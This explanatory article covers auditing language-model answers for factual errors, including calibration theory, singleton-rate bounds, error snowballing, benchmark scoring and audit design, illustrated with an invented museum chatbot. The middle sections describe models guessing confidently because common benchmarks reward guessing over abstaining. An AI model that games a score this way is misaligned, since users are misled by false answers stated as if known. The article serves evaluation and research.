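# Auditing and testing language-model outputs for factual errors

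## What counts as a factual error and what it takes to audit one

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answers a question by generating text one small piece at a time. Much of that text is true, but some is false, and the false parts usually read just like the true ones. Auditing a model's output for factual errors means splitting it into single statements, checking each against a source more trustworthy than the model, and keeping a record that lets someone else review the work. Any organisation that gives the public model-written answers has a reason to do this.

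### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is often one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it could add next, given all the text so far (the next-token probabilities). The software then samples a token, which means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the step.

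The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives 60% to one year, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. At T = 1, these probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. When T is close to zero, the software selects the most likely token almost every time, which makes the answer more repeatable but doesn't make it true.

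The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that comes next in the text becomes more probable. None of that text is labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. Later training, on example conversations and ratings of answers, turns the program into an assistant that follows instructions and sometimes replies "I don't know". Retrieval happens after training, when a question arrives. The software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the text that the model continues.

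### A museum assistant's answer

In an invented example, a visitor asks a town museum's chat assistant about the local bridge. The answer contains five claims. A claim is the smallest statement in an output that someone can check on its own.

1. The bridge opened in 1887. This is true.
2. Elin Marsh designed it. This is also true.
3. It was the country's first steel bridge. This is false, but many people believe it and many texts repeat it.
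4. Marsh's date of birth was 4 March 1851. This is false, and one obscure source records the correct date.
5. The information comes from a history of the bridge published in 1962. No such book exists.

### What a factual error is

A factual error is a statement in a model's output that is false about the world, whether it is worded confidently or tentatively. Claims 3, 4 and 5 are all factual errors. Claim 4 would still be an error if the assistant had put "probably" in front of Marsh's birth date.

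People often confuse factual error with unfaithfulness to a source document. Suppose the museum's software retrieves a leaflet and instructs the model to answer from it. The leaflet misprints the opening year as 1878, but the model gives the correct year, 1887, which is unfaithful to the leaflet. The model also repeats the leaflet's false story about the first steel bridge, and so makes a factual error while staying faithful to the leaflet. An auditor who checked only against the leaflet would misjudge both claims.

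The two faults can also coincide. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) described asking Claude, Anthropic's model, to summarise a 2018 paper that Illingworth co-wrote about poetry workshops and environmental change. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, had nothing to do with memory and contained no such figure. The summary also gave the wrong year. Both statements misreport the paper, and they are also factual errors about the world, because a published paper is part of it.

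An outdated answer was once true but is now a factual error. If the bridge closed to cars last spring and the assistant still directs drivers across it, the claim is false today, even though it was correct when someone wrote the training text. A claim that carries its own date ("in 2024 the bridge was open to cars") remains true. The auditor therefore has to decide what date each claim must be true for before looking anything up. Marking outdated errors separately is also useful, because newer documents may correct them but won't correct the error about Marsh's birthday.

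An abstention is a reply that declines to answer or states that the model does not know. It makes no claim about the bridge, so it cannot be false about it. Counting abstentions as errors, or leaving them out of the count, badly distorts a comparison. OpenAI published results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many false answers. Both models were wrong on most of the questions they did answer (54% for the newer model and 76% for the older one). Models guess partly because common scoring methods give no credit for abstaining. However, an assistant that abstained on every question would make no errors but would not help the museum's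 visitors.

These failures are usually called "hallucinations", but people use the word for different things. One OpenAI article uses it in three ways. The first is when a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", and the second is "plausible but false statements". The third equates the hallucination rate with the error rate on SimpleQA, which includes every wrong answer, confident or not.

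Research benchmarks define the term even more broadly. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) describes two classification schemes, each with six types of hallucination. One, from the benchmark HaluEval 2.0, has categories for outdated, incomplete and unverifiable statements, and the other has a category for subjective ones. An incomplete answer may contain nothing false. Two published hallucination rates can therefore differ widely because they are based on different counting rules, and a reader has to find those rules before comparing the rates.

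Some critics object to the word "hallucination." A writer in The Wire, an Indian news outlet, argued that it implies perception, and that a language model has no sense impressions to go wrong. Dolan (2024), in *Scholars*, reported on academics who prefer "bullshitting." Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, use the plainer "factual mistakes" and trace them to how chatbots pick up probabilistic patterns in training data. Auditors can avoid this dispute by using "factual error," because the term describes only the statement, and they can count errors without knowing what happened inside the model.

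### Why reading is not enough

The evidence suggests that even a careful person can't reliably find errors just by reading the answer. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers, according to the university's research news page *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. Because the two systems differ in style as well as accuracy, users may have noticed errors but still given the eloquent system a high rating for its prose. If a museum judges its assistant by visitor ratings, a rewrite of the assistant's style could therefore hide a fall in its accuracy.

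Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar isolated the effect of a chatbot's style by holding its accuracy fixed. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), written for Penn State University, describes their experiment. Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent the chatbot one question from a prepared pool, received false information and then rated the chatbot's credibility. Some used a highly conversational version and others a less conversational one. Participants found the highly conversational version's information more credible, even when it was absurd. One of the false statements was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

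The same experiment tested remedies. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, some could choose whether to click, and some had no button. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify, and nearly half of those given the choice did. A disclaimer under the museum's chat window would probably have about the same effect as the icon.

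Whether someone checks a chatbot's answers seems to depend largely on the person. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that some users always fact-checked the answers and others never did, although all of them had the tools to do so. A warm tone made users more likely to agree with incorrect answers. User complaints are a poor substitute for an audit because they come from the people who check, and the errors that reach everyone else go unreported.

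Wrong answers can also make readers more confident. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. With advice from an AI that was regularly wrong, participants answered correctly a third as often and were more than twice as confident, according to PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*, a Hungarian news report. The questions were chosen to be hard to answer from memory, but an auditor who knows nothing about Elin Marsh would have much the same difficulty with claim 4.

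A study of newspaper corrections by Iwamoto and colleagues suggests that experienced copy editors have learned to look for mistakes that language models rarely make. The three researchers, who worked at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, sorted 234 corrections that the paper had printed between 2020 and 2023. In 49 of them the mistake was a typical human slip: a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a number with the wrong count of digits ("two tons" for "20 thousand tons"), or a wrong unit or period ("per barrel" for "per gallon"). The researchers found one such slip among 620 false answers from two collections of model errors.

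The model errors replaced correct details with similar ones. One former prime minister's name replaced another's, and a wrong number usually had as many digits as the right one. The evidence on names is stronger because it comes from 245 false answers that models produced in the ordinary way, whereas the evidence on numbers comes from 375 that were deliberately induced for the benchmark.

Errors in digits and units are also easier to catch, because they tend to produce absurd values. Iwamoto and colleagues give the example of a record for the heaviest human body stated as 635 grams, which readers can tell is wrong without looking it up. Like-for-like errors are harder to catch because the wrong value is still plausible. For example, someone whose bridge opened in 1887 could easily have been born on 4 March 1851, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that date if it were wrong.

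Checking for errors remains difficult when another model does the reading, at least if that model has no sources to consult. Iwamoto and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words in newspaper text. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of marked words that were wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that it marked). On articles with planted errors, precision was 79% and recall 39%, for an F1 of 52%. On 147 real errors from printed corrections, F1 was 17%. These were human errors in Japanese, and newer models may do better, but the gap suggests that testing a checking tool only on planted errors may overstate how well it performs on real ones.

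Illingworth spotted the invented 27% because the paper was Illingworth's own. Readers of somebody else's paper or a museum chatbot's answers need help from outside the text. *On trusting chatbots*, by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources of information and reaches the related conclusion that chatbots pose a new problem for anyone deciding what to believe.

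### Testable claims and auditable outputs

A person or another model judges the claim against a reference (an outside source or answer key) and labels it right, wrong or undecidable. This works only if the claim is testable, meaning that some practical procedure could show it to be false.

Whether a check is "affordable" under that definition depends on the claim and on how much time the auditor has. An auditor could settle the opening date and the designer from the council's records in an afternoon. Finding one earlier steel bridge anywhere in the country would refute claim 3, though a judge who consults a popular guidebook will find the claim confirmed there. Claim 4 is testable for an auditor who has time to track down the obscure source, but practically untestable for one who has ten minutes per claim. Claim 5 requires a search of library catalogues, and an empty result is stronger evidence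 when the catalogues are more complete.

An output as a whole is auditable when an outsider can later establish what it was, which system produced it, and which sources that system used, and can repeat the check. This requires recording the question, the answer, the exact model version, any passages the software retrieved, and the reference the judge used for each claim.

An output can be auditable and still contain claims that nobody can test. Suppose Marsh left no letters or diaries, and the assistant had added that Marsh privately disliked the finished bridge. If the museum stored everything about that exchange, an outsider could reconstruct it, repeat the search for evidence and reach the first judge's verdict of "undecidable". That verdict is legitimate and needs its own category in the tally, because a judge who can choose only "right" or "wrong" will have to guess.

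The opposite case, in which a claim can be checked but its source can't be traced, is probably more common. A visitor reads the five claims on a screen in the museum's lobby and later writes an angry letter about the steel bridge. The claim is testable, and any engineering historian could refute it, so the museum can correct it. But the museum kept no log, so nobody can establish whether the assistant gave that answer, which model was running that day, or whether the mistake came from a leaflet. Asking the assistant again doesn't settle this, because sampling may produce a different answer (though some errors recur every time) and the supplier may have replaced the model since.

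## How word-by-word prediction produces false statements

Sampling explains why the museum's assistant may give a different birth date for Elin Marsh each time a visitor asks. It doesn't explain why false dates have any probability at all, or why the assistant offers one instead of saying it doesn't know. Researchers can explain much of this for models fresh from pretraining, but less completely for finished assistants. Both explanations begin with a property called calibration.

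### Calibration

A language model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% probability should be right. A calibrated model can still be inaccurate. Suppose a model has no information about a group of people's birthdays and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Each date is right about once in 365 times, as its probability implies, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though nearly every birthday it produces is false.

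Calibration is harder to measure on free-form answers because a model can word the same answer differently, as in "1887" and "it opened in 1887". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They checked how often the largest group was right. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Models with only pretraining were nearly all well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Many models with further training were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics problems, even in models with only pretraining.

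Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, though calibration is not its objective. At each step, the penalty is larger when the model gave less probability to the text that actually came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty. If a model gives 70% probability to a class of answers that are right only 60% of the time, lowering all of those probabilities somewhat would reduce the total penalty. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the penalty. They assume that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, and their measurements fit that assumption.

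### Judging statements and producing them

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their proof links producing true statements to the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Any language model can do the judging without extra training. An experimenter looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement, and labels the statement valid if that probability is above a threshold and an error if it is not. If this procedure often gives the wrong label, the model must also generate many errors. Theorem 1 states the relation:

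err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of errors. Together they make up all plausible texts, and |V| and |E| are the number of texts in each set.
- p is the distribution of the training text, so p(x) is the probability of a text x. The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, or p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the model, and p̂(x) is the probability that it generates x.
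- err is p̂(E), the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_iiv is the share of wrong labels in the "is it valid?" test. Half of the test items come from p, and the other half come evenly from E. The label is "valid" if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|.
- δ is the absolute difference between p̂(T) and p(T), where T is the set of texts with p̂(x) above 1/|E|. It is a weak measure of miscalibration.

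The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the only mislabeled texts are errors. Each error has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, because half of the test is spread evenly over |E| errors. But the model generates each of these errors with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. The probability of generating an error above the threshold is therefore at least twice the rate of wrong labels there.

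B is the set of texts at or below the threshold. The wrong labels in B all fall on valid texts, and twice their weight in the test equals p(B), because the training text contains no errors. The model's probability for B differs from p(B) by δ. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can belong to valid texts, since B contains at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − δ − |V|/|E|, belongs to errors. Adding the results for T and B gives the theorem.

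Claim 4 of the museum's answer illustrates how the terms combine. Suppose a visitor asks only for the day and month of Marsh's birth, and the training text never gives them. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. A model with no information gives every date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure labels all of them errors. It is right about the 364 false dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

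The inequality holds for any model, but it is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small, for the reason given above. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the same work points out that an auditor can estimate δ by comparing how many training texts and how many generated texts exceed the threshold. The auditor needs samples of the training text and access to the model's probabilities, and a museum that rents its assistant from a supplier will usually have neither.

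### Facts that appear only once

Turning the theorem into an error rate requires an estimate of how many of the facts that people ask about are missing from the training text. Nobody can list these facts, but Alan Turing devised a method for estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item drawn from a source is not already in the sample. His estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. An item removed at random from the sample will be absent from the rest only if it occurred once, so the share of such items indicates how often a draw brings something new.

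Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if its answer appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If the training data contains a million mentions of birthdays, and 200,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. A calibrated pretrained model should then give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions.

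Training can't depend on a birthday that the training text lacks, so the proof can treat that birthday as if it were picked at random after training. The labels produced by the model's probabilities are then no better on average than a coin toss, so err_iiv is 1/2 for people whose birthdays are missing from the text. Theorem 1 doubles this to 1, so the model's error rate is at least roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

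For birthdays, the full result is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. The terms in the middle matter more than the slogan suggests. With N at one million they subtract about 12 percentage points from the 20%, leaving a guaranteed minimum of less than 8%. With 100 million examples they subtract about 2 points. The 20% also refers to questions as often as they come up in the data, so one celebrity's birthday counts for more than an engineer's.

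The theorem is consistent with a model getting the singletons themselves right. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in its training data, including answers that appear once. It errs only on questions whose answers never appeared, but its error rate is still close to the singleton rate, because the share of singletons indicates how much is missing from the training data.

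This matters for claim 4 because one obscure source records Marsh's birthday. If the developers' training text didn't include that source, the date belongs to the missing mass and the model can only guess. If the text did include it, the birthday is a singleton, and we can't determine from the theorem whether this model retained it. An auditor outside the company can't tell which is true. Either way, a one-off detail about an obscure person is a better place to look for errors than the opening date of a well-documented bridge.

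The singleton result rests on the strong assumptions that the training text contains no falsehoods, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the questions people ask have the same distribution as those in the training data. It also requires each question to have one correct answer, which is random and independent of the other answers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training text contains falsehoods (as with the steel bridge in claim 3) or states the same fact in several ways.

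The assumption that facts follow no pattern can make the estimate too pessimistic. Kalai and Vempala's original 2024 result treated every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) distinguishes showing that a calibrated model must sometimes err from showing how often, and an assumption of this kind is what makes the error rate roughly equal to the missing mass. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) replaced this assumption with a "frontier" of statements that are more plausible than the rest. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them makes one discovery for every falsehood. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and those trained on data with more singletons made more correct new predictions.

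Marsh's birth year is partly predictable, because the designer of a bridge that opened in 1887 was probably born between about 1820 and 1865. A guessed year will therefore sometimes be right, but the opening date doesn't help predict the day or month.

### Experiments on singletons and calibration

Nobody outside the large developers can vary the singleton rate of a commercial model, so the tests use small models. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often facts repeated. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows this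 share to rise more slowly than the singleton rate if miscalibration also rises, as it did here.

They then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again made fewer false statements when the data had fewer singletons. They also tested the effect of calibration by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training, which made the smallest T5 model overconfident about the repeated facts. With the singleton rate fixed at about 28%, that model's rate of false statements fell by roughly 40%.

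That finding supports the theory's counterintuitive implication that worse calibration can mean fewer errors, but the remedy has drawbacks. Late repetition increased false statements in both GPT-2 models, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. In the T5 model, accuracy on direct questions, such as a named person's birthday, leveled off after the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have kept improving it. Free text apparently improved because the model generated familiar facts more often, with no increase in what it could recall. These models are very small by current standards, and Kalai and Vempala were the paper's reviewers, so larger and more independent tests would be useful.

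### Errors that the singleton rate doesn't explain

Some errors arise because a model represents a subject badly, even though the training text covers it well. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Modern models process that word as chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so they don't have direct access to its letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter before answering and got the right count, 1. Theorem 1 applies to such cases, because a model that can't tell right counts from wrong ones has a high err_iiv, but the singleton rate would not predict these errors.

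Invented references are harder to explain. Book and article titles tend to appear many times, in catalogs, reading lists and other publications, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet chatbots are notorious for making up references. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none gave the right title or year. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is a conjecture, but it fits claim 5, the nonexistent history of the bridge from 1962. An auditor shouldn't assume that a reference is correct because real books are well documented.

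The theorem also doesn't show that every language model must produce falsehoods. OpenAI's preprint describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it replies "I don't know" far more often than such replies appear in the training text. Its δ is therefore so large that the lower bound on its error rate no longer implies that it must make errors.

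Adding more abstentions to the training text wouldn't be enough to fix this. The singleton result already allows for training examples that say "I don't know", and a calibrated model reproduces them as often as they occur. But people write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, which has little to do with whether the model lacks it. A model needs to abstain when its own probabilities are spread across many answers. Developers can teach it to do this after pretraining, so the 20% figure is not a forecast of a finished assistant's error rate.

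### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Training after pretraining reduces errors, including many misconceptions that models pick up from their training text, but guessing has proved harder to remove. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A blind guess at Marsh's day and month of birth has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Guessing therefore always gives the higher expected score, however small the chance of being right. Of the ten influential benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave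 some, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

Their own test shows how this lowers a cautious model's score. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. It got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When told to always make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so most of the abstentions were justified. Yet abstaining lowered the model's accuracy by nearly six points, enough to put it behind the older o4-mini, as in OpenAI's earlier results.

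A second test applied a simple safeguard to four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a question twice and checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the software replaced the answer with an abstention. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, false answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. For xAI's Grok 4, false answers fell from about 47% to 15%, and correct answers fell from 49% to 36%. Accuracy dropped for all four models, so a developer who compared versions by accuracy alone would have rejected the safeguard each time.

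The evidence for the incentive to guess is good, but how strongly developers respond to it is less certain because nobody has compared developers who train under different scoring rules. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy, so benchmark scores can't be the only influence. Better training won't eliminate the problem because, as OpenAI notes in its summary of the research, some questions have no available answer. On those questions, guessing will always be the better strategy unless the scoring rule rewards abstention.

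### How one false statement makes the next likelier

So far we have considered statements one at a time, but the museum's answer contains five claims. The model generates each token from all the text before it, including its own earlier mistakes. If the assistant has just given the wrong birth year for Marsh, a sentence about Marsh's age when the bridge opened will probably match the wrong year. Earlier researchers named this pattern "hallucination snowballing". They found that a model can go on to justify a statement that it would identify as false if shown it separately.

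In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors build up in eleven open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families. The models wrote long answers without step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic's Claude split the answers into claims and labeled each one supported or unsupported, using web search in most tests. An unsupported claim isn't always false, so the share of unsupported claims approximates the error rate. Chakrabarti then fitted a curve to estimate how that share changes from the start of an answer to its end.

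The table gives the results for the Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of prompts on many subjects. The end rate follows from the two columns before it. The curve describes a typical answer, so the average of the start and end rates needn't match the last column.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise by end | Unsupported at end | Supported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 37% |
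| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 52% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 59% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 65% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 69% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 75% |

The largest model makes fewer unsupported claims than any of the others, even at the end of its answers. It starts with far fewer errors than the smallest model, but its error rate then grows much more steeply in relative terms. The paper bases its title and its claim that bigger models are less reliable on this relative growth, which looks larger when the starting rate is small. In percentage points, the rate rises by about 9 for the smallest model, 23 for the 4-billion model and 17 for the largest.

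The overall share of supported claims also rises with model size in nearly every comparison across the three families and three sets of prompts. Both exceptions are between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, where the share fell from 67% to 65% on biographies and from 42% to 37% on subjects taken from real conversations with chatbots. But the drop in accuracy from the beginning of an answer to its end also grows with size. An auditor who checks only the first few claims will therefore get too favorable a picture, which may be off by a factor of two or more for a large model.

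Errors may also increase toward the end of an answer because answers tend to begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones. Chakrabarti addressed this by comparing claims that followed an unsupported claim with claims that followed a supported one, using only answers that contained both kinds. This analysis covered the four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. In the largest, 50% of claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. In the smallest, the figures were 80% and 74%.

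Using only mixed answers excludes subjects on which a model gets everything right or everything wrong, but it doesn't remove difficult stretches within an answer, such as a paragraph about an engineer's childhood. Neighboring errors can also have unrelated causes. The museum's answer ends with three false claims in a row, and each can be explained without the earlier errors. The first repeats a popular belief, the second fills a gap in the training text, and the third is an invented reference of the kind that chatbots produce even about well-documented subjects.

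Chakrabarti therefore also intervened while the models were writing. The software ran a larger model from the same family alongside each one and detected places where the larger model gave a high probability to a token that the smaller one had underrated. At those places, it spread the disagreement between the two models more evenly across the possible next tokens while keeping the average disagreement the same. In the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74% across six models. Making the disagreement less even gave little or no benefit in the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the improvement didn't come simply from interfering with the models.

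This is the paper's best evidence that events during generation contribute to later errors. But it includes only about 20 answers for each Qwen3 and OLMo model, and Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

A narrower version of the experiment changed only the words between two successive unsupported claims, and 21% to 60% of the second claims became supported. These figures overstate the effect of the change, because the experiment used only cases in which the second claim was originally unsupported, and generating the text again would have corrected some of them anyway. In the 8-billion-parameter model, half of the claims that follow an unsupported claim are supported without any intervention.

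Follow-on errors may also be harder to detect. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's resampled answers differ in meaning, and a high value is a common warning sign of error. In the same four Qwen3 models, it was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. There were 10,900 of these follow-on claims and 2,858 first claims. A check that relies on disagreement between answers could therefore give a weaker signal for most of the errors.

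Chakrabarti's method allows another explanation for these values. The comparison used 25 fresh answers to the original prompt, and a separate program judged whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If an answer includes an unusual detail, most of the fresh answers won't mention it. They will all be classed as "neither" and produce a low entropy, even if the model would give a different version of the detail each time it was asked directly. The published comparison also covers only unsupported claims. Without the values for supported ones, an auditor can't work out how many follow-on errors a given alarm threshold would miss.

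## Designing the test and estimating an error rate

Research on other models can suggest where the museum's assistant is likely to go wrong, but not how often it does. To measure that, an auditor must question the assistant, check its answers and count the errors. The resulting error rate depends heavily on decisions the auditor makes before counting.

### Which system to test

A company's public chatbot and the model it rents to developers may behave differently even if they share a name. The chatbot usually adds hidden instructions and filters, and often web search. Developers often get the model without these additions through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send questions automatically.

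In a 2024 test of election information, researchers sent questions through an API to several models, including Meta's LLaMA 2, and rated 51% of the answers inaccurate. According to VOA, the US international broadcaster, Meta criticized this method and pointed to Meta AI, its product for the public. The objection is fair if the 51% is meant to describe what voters see, but weaker if it describes the models themselves, which other organizations can build into their own chatbots.

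The auditor should test the chat window that the museum's visitors use, which combines a rented model with the museum's own instructions and leaflets, rather than the supplier's public chatbot. If the window can't take hundreds of questions automatically, the auditor can send the full set through the API, with the same instructions and leaflets, and type 50 of the questions into the window by hand. A large difference between the two sets of 50 answers would mean that the API isn't a fair substitute. The supplier may replace the model without notice, so it helps to finish the test within a few days.

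### Which questions to ask

An error rate applies only to the kind of questions used to measure it. The museum's best source is a random sample of questions that visitors have asked. But if most of these concern opening hours, a sample of 80 may include only a handful about the bridge. The auditor can instead sample practical and historical questions separately and weight each result by that kind's share of visitors' questions. Suppose 90% of questions are practical and 2% of the claims in their answers are false, while 10% are historical and 25% of the claims are false. If all answers contain about the same number of claims, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25%, or 4.3%. An auditor who asked equal numbers of each kind and forgot the weights would report 13.5%.

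A test built from popular questions can also miss local errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, points out that voting rules in the United States differ between states and often between counties, and that they change between elections. A chatbot that answers every national question correctly could still send voters in one county to the wrong place to vote.

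Benchmarks usually draw their questions differently. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues describe a test of factual recall by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Software based on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers tried the questions on leading models and used the results to keep the set difficult. A model that gets 40% of these questions wrong will probably do much better on the questions people ordinarily ask.

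Their rules for wording are useful for any audit. Each question must have one correct answer and contain all the context it needs. The software changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it threw out a question about a copper mine's output that it couldn't make precise. "Who built the bridge?" is also ambiguous, because the answer could be Elin Marsh, the contractor or the town council.

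Asking new questions is generally a better use of money than repeating old ones. When Jackson and colleagues ran the whole test ten times on a sample of models, the scores hardly changed. The auditor should write the answer key before seeing any answers, because a plausible answer can influence what a person accepts as correct.

### What to count

An auditor can report the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain a false claim. These figures can differ widely. If each answer contains five claims, 9.3% of claims are false, and the errors fall at random, about 39% of answers will contain at least one error (1 − 0.907⁵). If errors tend to occur together in the same answers, fewer answers will contain one. Users may care more about the share of answers with errors, because one false claim can spoil an answer. Claims are the more useful unit for finding and correcting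 errors.

Counting errors per answer favors models that write little. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Monperrus, a researcher at the Swedish university KTH, asked models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and personally checked the results. Of the 33 models in the ranking, 13 made no errors, including GPT-5-nano, which wrote the shortest biography. The longest, by gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and contained at least ten errors. Some of that difference arises because a longer biography gives a model more chances to be wrong.

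Counting claims has the opposite weakness, because padding lowers the rate. Three of the five claims (60%) in the museum's answer are false. If the assistant added five trivial but true claims about bridges, the rate would fall to 30% and the visitor would be no better informed. The average number of false claims per answer is therefore worth reporting as well.

The definition of failure can affect the error rate even more than the unit does. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% of those answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

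Omissions cause similar confusion. The US nonprofit States United tested ChatGPT and Google AI on common voter questions before the 2026 midterms. Its report *AI and Elections* describes incomplete and inconsistent answers, though accuracy was improving. An answer that leaves out a registration deadline can do real harm, but the auditor should count omissions separately from false claims.

The auditor also needs a rule for claims the judge can't settle. If there are 20 of these among 400 claims, the auditor can calculate the error rate twice, first treating all 20 as true and then treating them all as false. The two rates will differ by five percentage points. If that range is too wide to be useful, the museum needs better references more than a larger sample.

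### How to score abstentions

Guessing pays when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so an auditor needs a measure that separates them. Artificial Analysis uses three. Let c be the number of correct answers, p the number that are right but not at the required level of detail, i the number of incorrect answers and a the number of abstentions. Then:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
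- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

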